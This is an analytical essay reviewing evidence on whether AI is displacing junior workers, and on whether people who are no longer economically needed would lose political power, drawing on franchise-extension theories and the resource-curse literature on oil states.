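Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

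The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, as Harvard economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in his newsletter Forked Lightning. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that occupations that consist largely of carrying out tasks, rather than judging the results, already had weaker job growth before the pandemic.

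Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends began early. In their data, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom by late 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years, which the end of the boom alone would not explain. Accounting for remote work reduced their 18-point gap only to about 15 points. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires.

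The two groups used different data, which may explain the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and classified workers by the seniority of their role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and classified workers by age. Remote work probably explains some of the early decline, but it explains less well why the gap kept widening or why the gap appears mainly where people hand whole tasks to AI.

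Both explanations could be true. Deming suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could read, which made the tasks easier to hand to AI later. The distinction matters for the irrelevance argument because, if remote work is the main cause, firms still need people to do the work but prefer those with more experience.

### Recent graduates in the summer of 2026

If AI were keeping many young people out of work, their unemployment rate should also rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. They chose these months partly because they thought 2026 might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show.

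Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;* puts the rate at 7.3 percent, and TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives a range of 6.3 to 7.8 percent for summers since 2022. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

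This result is compatible with the payroll data. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a restaurant job, there is one fewer young person in an exposed occupation, but she isn't counted as unemployed. She may also take a job that someone without a degree would otherwise have had. AI would then raise unemployment among non-graduates, and comparing graduates with non-graduates would hide some of its effect. The same problem weakens an argument in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, which concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market, since unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees.

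Fairlie and Wu's comparison with older graduates largely avoids this problem. Their findings make it unlikely that graduate unemployment has risen greatly so far, but they can't rule out a smaller shift into worse jobs.

### More code than finished software

AI's abilities have grown faster than its measurable effects on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on a fixed set of economically valuable tasks. They also cite surveys finding that close to half of American workers used AI.

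In September 2023, only 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes, so part of any jump around that date may come from the new wording. Even with consistent wording, the survey would count a firm that uses AI to draft a few emails the same as one that has automated an entire department.

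Programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work, so software is a good place to see what happens after people adopt it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had just adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier.

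AI tools increased the number of commits (saved sets of changes to a program) by up to 180 percent, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 percent and the number of releases (finished versions ready for use) by 30 percent. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise. The study mostly leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the effect could differ.

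Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, test and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

$$Y = \left(\frac{X^{-3} + H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

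where $X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is the human effort at the next stage and $Y$ is the output of that stage. If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, so does $Y$. Doubling the code raises $Y$ to about 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to about 1.26. To go further, a firm would need more human effort or an AI system that could do the reviewing too.

As long as this is true, the people who check AI's work are essential, and managers seem to agree. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) surveyed 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. Managers rated the importance of human review of AI's output at 4.3 out of 5, even for simple, standardised tasks. About 63 percent expected AI to have no effect on their entry-level hiring over the next two years, while 31 percent expected to hire fewer entry-level workers. Firms with falling revenue were more likely to expect cuts, so some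 managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

### What moves the labour share

Labour's share of US income, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60 percent, changes for many reasons, so a sharp fall would not by itself show that people were becoming economically irrelevant. The share can fall when unions weaken, when dominant firms raise prices without raising pay, or when companies move work abroad. In a recession, it often rises for a while because profits fall faster than wages. The measured share also depends on how much of a self-employed plumber's income statisticians count as pay for work.

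AI could also reduce labor's share of income without putting anyone out of work if its owners' income grew faster than wages, as in Restrepo's model. According to the May preprint, AI's need for computing has already increased investment in fixed assets and the concentration of capital. This could give technology companies more political influence well before most people's work stopped mattering.

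### Observations that would indicate irrelevance

In ordinary disruption, some occupations shrink while others grow, and displaced workers eventually find other jobs. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that job losses show up before job creation, so a few bad years for programmers or call-centre staff would not be strong evidence of anything beyond ordinary disruption.

Falling real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) across most occupations during rapid economic growth would be much stronger evidence. Real wages can also fall in a recession, when the economy shrinks, or in a single industry that loses customers. A broad fall during a boom would suggest that workers had nowhere better to go. Pay for nurses and builders might drop as former office workers competed for their jobs. The gap among young workers would also spread to experienced ones, and firms would begin dismissing people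 as well as hiring fewer.

The payroll data to June 2026 show little of this. Employment has grown in less exposed jobs, and experienced workers have kept their jobs. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising until automation is far advanced and then collapse, so one would expect healthy employment figures now whether or not a wage collapse is coming.

Wages are a poor guide to workers' leverage, and strikes would test it more directly. If port or electricity workers walked out and the ports and power stations kept running for months with almost no loss of output, those workers would have lost their leverage, whatever their pay. If the same thing happened in industry after industry, it would be hard to argue that the economy still needed most people.

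## How being needed has given people political power

The irrelevance argument rests partly on a claim about the past, that most people have had political power largely because rulers needed them. Rulers have depended on ordinary people mainly for work, taxes, military service and obedience as officials, all of which people can withhold. But rulers may instead have shared power because people could overthrow them, whether or not rulers needed them. This matters because automation could end rulers' need for people without ending the threat of overthrow.

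### Work, taxes and obedience

Workers have leverage because they can strike, and Sweden is a fairly clear example. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) describes how Sweden gave all men the vote for one chamber of parliament in 1909, after strikes and demonstrations. Full parliamentary government came in 1918, when the Conservatives feared that workers' protests would turn into a revolution.

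Strikes didn't always work, even when the economy plainly needed the strikers. *Like Voting Rights?*, an article sympathetic to the strikers, describes a Belgian strike for the vote that fell short of equal suffrage. Some men still had more votes than others until 1919. During Belgium's general strike of 1902, state officers opened fire in Louvain and twelve workers died.

The statistical evidence on strikes is also thin. Kim (2007) linked strikes to voting reforms in 12 Western European countries. But Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, report that the link is not robust after controlling for lasting differences between countries or for events that affected all of them at once.

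A government that depends on taxes needs a productive population willing to pay them, which gives people leverage. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states' reliance on their people for money and soldiers pushed governments towards more responsive institutions. Tilly's work is better evidence that rulers bargained with their subjects than that this bargaining led directly to universal voting. In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), Ticchi and Vindigni group him with scholars who studied how war changed institutions other than voting, such as a state's capacity to govern.

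Paying taxes also gave some people much more influence than others. Britain's 1832 Reform Act, which loosened the property rules for voting, produced an electorate of 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. When Sweden widened the vote for one chamber of parliament in 1909, the Conservatives kept control of the other partly by letting only taxpayers vote for it. If governments depended on taxes from AI companies, those companies' owners would gain influence in the same way. States that depend on oil revenue are a more direct test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes.

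Rulers also need obedience, but this gives leverage to a small group, the people who carry out their orders. A ruler needs police willing to break up a demonstration and officials willing to cancel an election. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. They can also overthrow a government that mistreats the part of the population they come from, or stand aside while others do.

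Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, which can protect even people whom nobody needs. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd of pensioners because his grandmother is in it. So if machines replaced nurses and drivers but not soldiers and officials, most people would lose their own leverage but could still have this protection. They would lose it too if machines also replaced soldiers and officials.

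### Mass armies

Many countries widened the vote during or just after major wars. Ticchi and Vindigni explain this with a model in which an elite depends on conscripts. Fighting hard is dangerous, and officers can't fully observe who is doing it, so the soldiers need something to gain from victory. The elite can promise them a share of the country's income, but it has a reason to break that promise once peace comes.

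Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe if the person making it will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Giving the soldiers the vote solves the problem because they can then set taxes themselves.

Ticchi and Vindigni show that an elite that doesn't dare change the constitution during a war can sometimes make a believable promise to change it afterwards. If another war is fairly likely to follow soon, breaking the promise would leave the elite with soldiers who won't fight in it. A promise of money alone is less believable, because the elite can stop paying once a long peace seems secure.

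The model also predicts that elites are most likely to grant the vote when they face a moderate threat. If the threat is small, the elite would rather risk defeat than make concessions. If it is very large, soldiers can trust the elite's promise of money because it will badly need them again. Ticchi and Vindigni think this explains why Prussia, and later Germany, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy.

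The timing of reforms only partly supports the theory. Germany and Austria introduced universal suffrage at the end of the First World War, but so did Sweden and the Netherlands, which had stayed neutral. Aidt and Jensen estimate that being at war raised the share of men who could vote by 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points in the short run. But war didn't help explain when countries passed their reforms.

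Mass armies may have produced other concessions besides the vote. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage have linked these armies to heavier taxes on the rich, which many people saw as a fair return for conscription.

Ticchi and Vindigni stress that their theory applies to mass armies, not professional ones. They cite the historian Brian Downing, who argues that early modern warfare destroyed many of continental Europe's parliaments. Rulers then mostly hired professional soldiers, so they needed money more than they needed willing citizens. Autonomous weapons could put rulers in a similar position, because rulers don't have to motivate drones to fight.

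### Why elites gave votes instead of money

Acemoglu and Robinson apply similar reasoning to revolution in a paper that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited when explaining the economics prize they shared that year. They ask why a rich elite would give the vote to a poor majority who would use it to tax the elite. If the elite feared a revolt, it could have paid people to stay at home instead.

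Their model has a rich minority, which starts with all the political power, and a poor majority. Each year goes as follows:

1. Everyone learns whether a revolt is possible that year. In most years it may not be, because the poor are badly organised.
2. The elite decides whether to give the poor the vote. If it doesn't, it chooses how much to tax itself and hand over.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys part of the economy, and the rich lose everything.
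4. If there is no revolt and the poor have the vote, they set the tax rate themselves.

The elite struggles to buy off the poor because the threat of revolt is temporary. A revolt may be impossible next year, and the elite will then stop paying. The poor know this, so they value an offer of money at little more than this year's payment.

Let $y$ be the income of the poor as a group in a normal year, $T$ the most that taxes can transfer to them, and $R$ the yearly income they would have after a revolt. Let $q$ be the chance that a revolt is possible in any given year, and $\beta$ the value people put on next year's income compared with this year's. Transfers can prevent a revolt only if

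$$y + \big[1 - \beta(1-q)\big]\,T \ge R.$$

If a revolt is always possible, $q$ is 1 and the transfers count in full. If it is possible only this year, $q$ is 0 and they count for $1-\beta$ of their full value.

Suppose the poor earn 50 a year, taxes can add at most 20, a revolt would leave them with 60 a year and $\beta$ is 0.9. The left-hand side is then $52 + 18q$. If a revolt is possible one year in four, the best offer of transfers is worth only 56.5 a year, so the poor would rather revolt. Granting them the vote prevents the revolt, because they can then collect the full 20 every year, which gives them 70. If a revolt is possible every other year, the best offer of transfers is worth 61 a year, more than a revolt would bring, so the elite can keep its monopoly on power.

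The model therefore implies, oddly, that a well-organised working class may be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party in the late nineteenth century. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced a welfare state partly to avoid revolution. Men over 25 could vote after 1870, but landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament couldn't appoint ministers.

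Acemoglu and Robinson attribute Germany's path to a constant threat from its workers, while Ticchi and Vindigni attribute it to one from abroad. In both accounts, people could trust a promise because whoever made it would keep needing their cooperation. Automation might permanently remove that reason for trust, so anyone negotiating with the owners of AI during the transition would be unwise to settle for a promise of money.

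In the model, the vote is safer than money because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it back. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people is relatively difficult once they can vote and have formed parties. Yet in 1850, new restrictions in France took the vote from 2.8 million men, only a year after all men had received it.

### An illustration with automation and policing

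The model can also show what happens when a majority loses its economic role. The figures here are illustrative and don't account for the problem of broken promises.

Suppose a country's income is 100, and a successful revolt would destroy 40 and leave 60 to the majority. If the majority starts with 50, the owners have to transfer 10 to prevent a revolt. If automation cuts the majority's income to 10 while total income stays the same, the owners have to transfer 50. If AI policing also cuts a revolt's chance of success to one in five, and failed rebels get nothing, a revolt is worth only 12 on average, so a transfer of 2 is enough.

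| Situation | Majority's own income | Average value of a revolt | Transfer needed | Majority ends with | Owners end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| After automation | 10 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| After automation, with AI policing | 10 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 88 |

In this model, automation alone doesn't change how much each side ends up with. It makes the majority poorer before transfers, which gives them more reason to revolt, so the owners have to pay them more to prevent it. Before automation, a revolt was worth the risk only if its chance of success was above five in six. Afterwards, a chance above one in six is enough. The majority loses its power when coercion becomes cheaper.

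Income from work still matters because it limits how much people can lose. If the same policing had arrived before automation, the majority would have received no transfer but kept its 50 from work. With both policing and automation, it ends with 12.

The example leaves out the power to strike. Suppose a general strike before automation would reduce output from 100 to 20. Even if the owners kept all of that, their income would fall from 50 to 20, so they would have good reason to make concessions. The strikers would lose their wages too, and might not be able to hold out for long. After automation, a strike would reduce output from 100 to 90, and the owners' income would stay at 90.

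Strikes are harder to defeat by force than revolts, since police can arrest train drivers but can't easily drive the trains. Strikes could therefore still give people leverage where policing is good enough to stop revolts. People who are no longer economically needed lose that leverage, but they could still revolt if policing is weak. The argument that economic irrelevance would cost most people their political power is therefore much stronger if policing also becomes good enough to stop revolts.

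The example also assumes that rebels could take over the economy and run it. Acemoglu and Robinson note that some wealth, such as people's skills, is harder to seize than other wealth. An automated economy would depend less on skills, so rebels should gain more by seizing it. But if the owners could lock the machines remotely, rebels might win control of the country and be unable to run most of its economy.

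### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

British history offers some support for the idea that elites granted votes out of fear. Riots preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867, and when the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced reform in 1831, he said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." But a historian can find unrest before almost any reform, so a proper test of the idea needs a measure of how frightened the elite was.

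Aidt and Jensen measure the threat of revolution indirectly by counting revolutions in other countries. When Parisians overthrew their king in July 1830, British politicians had reason to think something similar could happen in London. British politics is also less likely to have caused a revolution in Paris than a riot in London.

Their main sample covers 12 Western European countries between 1820 and 1938, and they count 16 major revolutionary events. An event qualifies if, for at least a month, two or more armed groups with substantial popular support each controlled important parts of a state.

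One additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major voting reform that year by 75 percent. For example, a 5 percent chance of reform would have risen to about 8 percent. Revolutions had a larger effect on countries closer to them, as one would expect if rulers were learning about their own danger.

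News of a revolution can also spread democratic ideals, so fear may not explain the whole effect. Aidt and Jensen tried to separate the two by accounting for the number of prominent liberal and radical writers and politicians in each country, and the effect of revolutions didn't shrink. They also calculate that unobserved factors would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as observed ones to explain away the result. These checks make a real effect likely, though a count of writers and politicians is a crude measure of what people believed.

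The bigger limitation for the irrelevance argument is that the study measures how dangerous people seemed, not how much they were needed. An angry crowd of unemployed men could frighten a king as much as an angry crowd of railway workers. The findings suggest that people won the vote when they seemed able to start a revolution, and they might still be able to start one after losing their economic role.

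Aidt and Jensen's own model shows how that could fail to help them. Its elite can repress a revolt instead of granting the vote, and it prefers to grant the vote only if

$$\sigma > \frac{y_A - y_D}{1-\beta}$$

where $\sigma$ is the cost of repression, and $y_A$ and $y_D$ are the elite's yearly incomes under autocracy and democracy. If democracy would cost the elite 20 a year and $\beta$ is 0.9, the elite would pay up to 200 for repression before it gave way. Anything that makes repression cheaper therefore makes reform less likely. Their measure of actual repression, the share of public spending that went to police and defence, did go with fewer voting rights, but the link was too weak to rule out chance.

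The two models disagree most about inequality. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, greater inequality makes democracy more likely because a revolt is harder to buy off with temporary payments, while in Aidt and Jensen's it makes repression more likely because the elite has more to lose from democracy. In the countries with usable data, foreign revolutions did less to widen the vote where incomes were more unequal. This finding gives people less reason to hope that the danger of revolt would protect them in an economy where a few owners received nearly everything.

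### Rivalry, ideas and movements

Members of the elite may also have widened the vote to gain an advantage over one another. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that politicians can win a few votes with favours, but to win many they have to offer things that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Elites who want those things may therefore prefer a larger electorate. Aidt and Jensen still find an effect of foreign revolutions after accounting for demand for such services, using the growth of cities as a rough measure.

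Party rivalry played a part in Britain's 1867 reform. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli helped defeat a Liberal reform bill, then passed a more radical one. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that he was chasing votes, and think both parties saw reform as inevitable and competed over its terms. His reform increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns, where his party was weak, and by only 45 percent in the counties, where it was strong, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Their explanation seems plausible, although the Conservatives may have sought votes and misjudged their chances.

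If rivalry was important, votes could remain useful after automation. Two factions of wealthy owners might still compete for the support of people without work, as long as elections decided which faction governed.

Changing ideas are another possible cause. Acemoglu and Robinson object that educated Europeans knew the arguments of Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Thomas Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden became democracies long after France and Britain began to widen the vote. But they accept that changing values were probably the main reason British women won the vote. The suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, and their leader, Emmeline Pankhurst, thought Parliament gave way only to terror, but the movement never came close to starting a revolution.

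This is a large exception, since women were about half of the adult population. Ticchi and Vindigni explain it by need, saying that women earned the vote by replacing men in factories during the world wars. But French women also did factory work in the First World War and couldn't vote until 1945. Women's work had also always been essential, so need alone can't explain when they won the vote.

Social movements such as the suffragettes, or the Chartists who campaigned for working men's votes in the 1830s and 1840s, don't fit neatly into any one theory. They spread ideas, organised protests and sometimes frightened governments. They also gave people a way to use their leverage together.

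Fear of revolution also seems a poor explanation of what governments do once people have the vote. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) argues that elites redistribute exactly as much as they must to prevent a revolution. He cites 2019 figures for the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1. Before taxes and transfers, it was almost the same in the United States (0.505) and Finland (0.512). Afterwards, it was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. On Ova's theory, Finland's rich would have to fear revolution much more than America's, which is hard to believe. Elections, parties and beliefs about fairness are more likely explanations.

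### Competition between states

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that democracy came from competition between countries rather than from moral progress, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies.

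*Democracy and International Conflict* (2016) offers one possible explanation, arguing that elites gained an advantage over foreign rivals by letting poorer citizens decide how much to spend on the military. These citizens paid less of the tax bill for weapons, so they were more willing to buy them. The paper presents supporting evidence from the history of Britain, France and the United States.

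Competition better explains why governments educated and looked after people than why they let them vote. Germany became one of the strongest powers in Europe before 1914 with good schools and a welfare state, but its parliament couldn't choose the government. If Downing is right, military competition had earlier helped to destroy parliaments. Its effect on ordinary people seems to have depended on what kind of army won wars.

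### Slaves and serfs

Societies have often depended on people who had no rights, which is the clearest evidence that being needed does not by itself give people political power. Enslaved people in the American South grew cotton, the country's most valuable export, and their owners needed them so badly that they went to war to keep them enslaved.

Russian serfs are an even harder case for the idea that being needed brings political power. The state depended on them to farm the land, pay the poll tax and, from the time of Peter the Great, fill a large conscript army, but they had no political power and most could not legally leave their villages. This lasted for a century and a half. When Tsar Alexander II prepared to free them, he told Moscow's nobles that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to start abolishing itself from below. The state had needed the serfs all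 along, but the reason he gave for freeing them was fear of revolt.

People can also lose rights they have already won while they are still needed. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, in which many had fought for the Union. By the early twentieth century, Southern states had taken the vote away from most of them through violence, poll taxes and literacy tests, even though those states still depended on their labour.

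These cases show that being needed is not enough to give people political power. Slaves and serfs, like the medieval peasants in Borretti's example, could rarely act together, and they faced terrible punishments for trying. An overseer could also see how much cotton someone had picked, so he could force people to work by threatening them.

Force is less effective when a ruler needs effort that is hard to observe. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, soldiers gain leverage because officers can't tell who is fighting hard. An engineer or a teacher can likewise do a job badly for months without anyone noticing. People's power therefore seems to have depended on rulers needing willing cooperation, and on people being able to withhold it together. This is narrower than the claim that being needed gives people power, but automation threatens this kind of power just as much. AI could do the skilled work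 that is hard to force out of people, and it could help employers monitor the people who still had jobs.

The case of slavery leaves open whether people would lose their political power if they lost their economic role, because it doesn't show that people can have power without being needed. The case of pensioners suggests that people might keep their power, at least in a country where others still have leverage.

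### When a state runs on AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce the state's dependence on its people in three areas. If AI produces most of the income that governments tax, they will have less reason to invest in their citizens' health and education. If machines do much of the work of police and soldiers, fewer people will be in a position to refuse an order. And if AI systems draft and interpret the law, people may find it too complicated to use in their own defence.

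People could lose political power without anyone abolishing elections. Politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and voters might find it increasingly hard to tell why the government had done something. Governments that kept more people involved could fall behind foreign rivals that did not. Duvenaud believes this same competitive pressure once favoured democracy.

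Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between economy, culture and state can spread harm as easily as they prevent it. A healthy state might restrain a runaway economy, and an active public might restrain the state, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes. AI companies could similarly use their profits to win looser rules, which would bring them more profits. AI-made media could meanwhile change what voters want.

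Attempts to fix one part of the system can weaken another. If people lost their wages and lived on state payments, they would be less exposed to the market but more dependent on the government. The government needs their taxes today, but it would then need very little from them.

This account of how the problem could spread is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong the effects would be. The same connections can also help people. In Britain, voting reform led to free schooling and labour laws, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national output in 1867 to nearly 19 percent by 1927.

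Duvenaud adds that unemployed citizens could seem more threatening to a government than employed ones. Most people today are too busy to block roads all day. He thinks that if 30 or 40 percent of the population had nothing but free time, a state that allowed as much protest as it does now would collapse. Governments have also had to let people move around freely so that they could get to work, and they would lose that reason for tolerating freedom. His prediction matches the illustration above, in which people without work have more reason to revolt and owners have more reason to pay for policing.

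How much political power people keep may depend on which jobs machines take over first. If a government automated its police and army while it still needed nurses and drivers, those workers could strike in response to abuses. If the nurses and drivers lost their jobs first, their safety would depend on whether human soldiers and officials were still willing to refuse orders on their behalf.

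## What oil-rich states show about governments that do not depend on their citizens

Some governments can already fund themselves by selling oil instead of taxing their people's work. Political scientists call a country that relies mainly on this kind of income a rentier state. Rentier states are the closest existing test of what happens to people's political power when their government needs little of their labour or taxes, and of whether votes and state payments then protect them.

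### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that AI will give governments and large companies the incentives of an oil state. The paper argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages collects more when its citizens earn more, so it gains by building schools, roads and reliable courts. Technology companies likewise give programmers free meals and do their laundry because programmers are hard to replace.

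If AI did the work instead, a government would collect its money from AI companies, and educating an engineer would add nothing to its revenue. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that governments would gain nothing by paying for schools even if, as some people expect, parents always want human teachers. A country that taxed AI to give everyone a basic income might also fall behind rivals that didn't.

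Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of revenue for the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By their figures, oil supplies about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies grew to supply shares like oil's in these two countries, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

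The weakest step in this argument is the inference that a government will neglect citizens whose money it doesn't need. Governments already spend heavily on pensions and health care for retired people, who will never repay the cost through taxes on their work, partly because retired people vote. Drago and Laine accept that a strong democracy can break the curse. The experience of democracies that came into oil money is therefore an important test of the argument.

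### How oil money could protect rulers

In economics, a rent is income from owning something scarce rather than from making something. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) credits Hussein Mahdavy's 1970 work on Iran with the modern idea of a state that lives on rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi, who edited an influential 1987 book on the subject with Giacomo Luciani, made the definition stricter. He required that foreigners pay the rent, that the state receive it directly, and that only a few people help produce it while everyone else shares it out or spends it.

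AI income would fit only part of this definition. Producing it would take few people, but many of the customers would be domestic, and private companies would receive the money before the state taxed it.

Luciani argues that oil protects rulers by letting them collect little or no tax, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money. A government can also use oil money to buy loyalty with public jobs and favours, and to stop independent business groups and associations from forming. If people still want democracy, it can afford more soldiers and police to resist them. In the Republic of Congo, an oil boom in the 1990s helped pay for a special presidential guard.

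Another explanation has more to do with society than with government policy. Economic growth usually moves people into education and skilled jobs, where they learn to organise and become harder to replace. Growth from oil may not do this, because oil fields employ few people. Of these explanations, this one is closest to the irrelevance argument because it concerns people's bargaining power as workers.

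Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar relied on local merchants for revenue and had to listen to them. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers less accountable to the merchants, who stayed rich but gave up much of their political influence. Another political scientist, John Waterbury, doubts that taxes matter so much in the Middle East generally. He found that heavy taxation there had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

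### Ross's test

Before Ross's study, most of the evidence came from individual countries in the Middle East, where nearly all governments were authoritarian. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and relating the score to its oil exports five years earlier. He accounted for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the year and the country's earlier democracy score. The part of his equation that matters here is

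$$\text{democracy} = -0.035 \times \text{oil} + 0.92 \times \ln(\text{income}) + \dots$$

where oil is the value of fuel exports as a percentage of the country's output, and income is output per person. In a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, at about 45 percent, oil would lower the score by about 1.5 points.

Oil also makes a country richer, which raises its democracy score in this equation. Suppose a country of 20 million people with an income of $1,720 each, the average in Ross's sample, begins to export $10 billion of oil a year. Oil now makes up 22.5 percent of its output, which lowers its score by 0.78 points. But income per person rises by 29 percent, which adds 0.24, so the net loss is 0.54. A country that started with $8,000 per person would lose only 0.16. Rich countries may therefore be at less risk, although AI income could be far larger, relative to the rest of the economy,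 than income from a single oil field.

Metals and other minerals had much the same effect as oil. Exports of food and other crops did not, and food exports were associated with slightly more democracy. Farming employs many people, so this fits the idea that being needed gives people power. But income from crops goes mostly to private growers rather than to the state, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

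Ross had less success explaining why oil has this effect. If oil works by letting governments keep taxes low, accounting for taxes should remove much of the effect, but it removed only 17 percent. Accounting for government spending removed 7 percent, and for military spending 6 percent. Each explanation may be partly right, but his measures of them leave most of the effect unexplained.

A more basic difficulty is also that Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Ross reports in a footnote that oil's effect lost statistical significance when he used fixed effects, a method based only on changes within each country over time.

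### The dispute over two centuries of data

A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries and so come to rely on oil, in which case bad government causes the reliance on oil, rather than the reverse. Haber and Menaldo (2011) based their challenge on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using records going back to 1800 to track how each country changed. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only 8 seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 seemed to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse and that there might even be a blessing.

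Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data but allowed oil's effect to change over time. Countries produced very little oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced at least $100 worth per person in a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. One estimate puts governments' share of the profit at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974.

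Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross also object to comparing oil states only with their own past. Oil states became more democratic on average after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil changed much more, and that comparison misses the difference.

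This reply is convincing about the comparison, but the size and cause of the effect are less certain. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,600 or so of yearly oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they date the change from 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it from 1984. They think nationalisation made the difference but acknowledge they can't prove it. In a later review of the field, Ross (2015) judged that robust evidence shows petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

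If Andersen and Ross are right about nationalisation, the political effect of AI income will depend on who receives it. Today it goes mainly to private companies, as oil income did before the 1970s. Oil states would therefore be a good guide to countries whose governments owned AI or taxed it heavily, but a poor one to countries where private owners kept most of the money, especially since oil wells cannot move and AI companies can take much of their business abroad.

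### Democracies that find oil

*The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014), which used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, found that greater dependence on oil and minerals made a dictatorship less likely to become a democracy but had no appreciable effect on whether a democracy survived. A study by Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei had a similar result. Resource windfalls had no political effect in democracies, but they made dictatorships more autocratic, except for deeply entrenched ones, where they had almost no effect.

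Wiens and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. If voters can already inspect a government's accounts and remove it from office, they can monitor the oil money when it arrives. If a ruler gets the money first, he can use it to stop anyone from gaining those powers.

*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares each of 12 countries with a weighted average of other countries, chosen to resemble it before its oil discoveries peaked. After the peak, the 12 countries were on average 8 percent less democratic than their comparison groups. India and Colombia, which had been highly democratic beforehand, showed no significant change.

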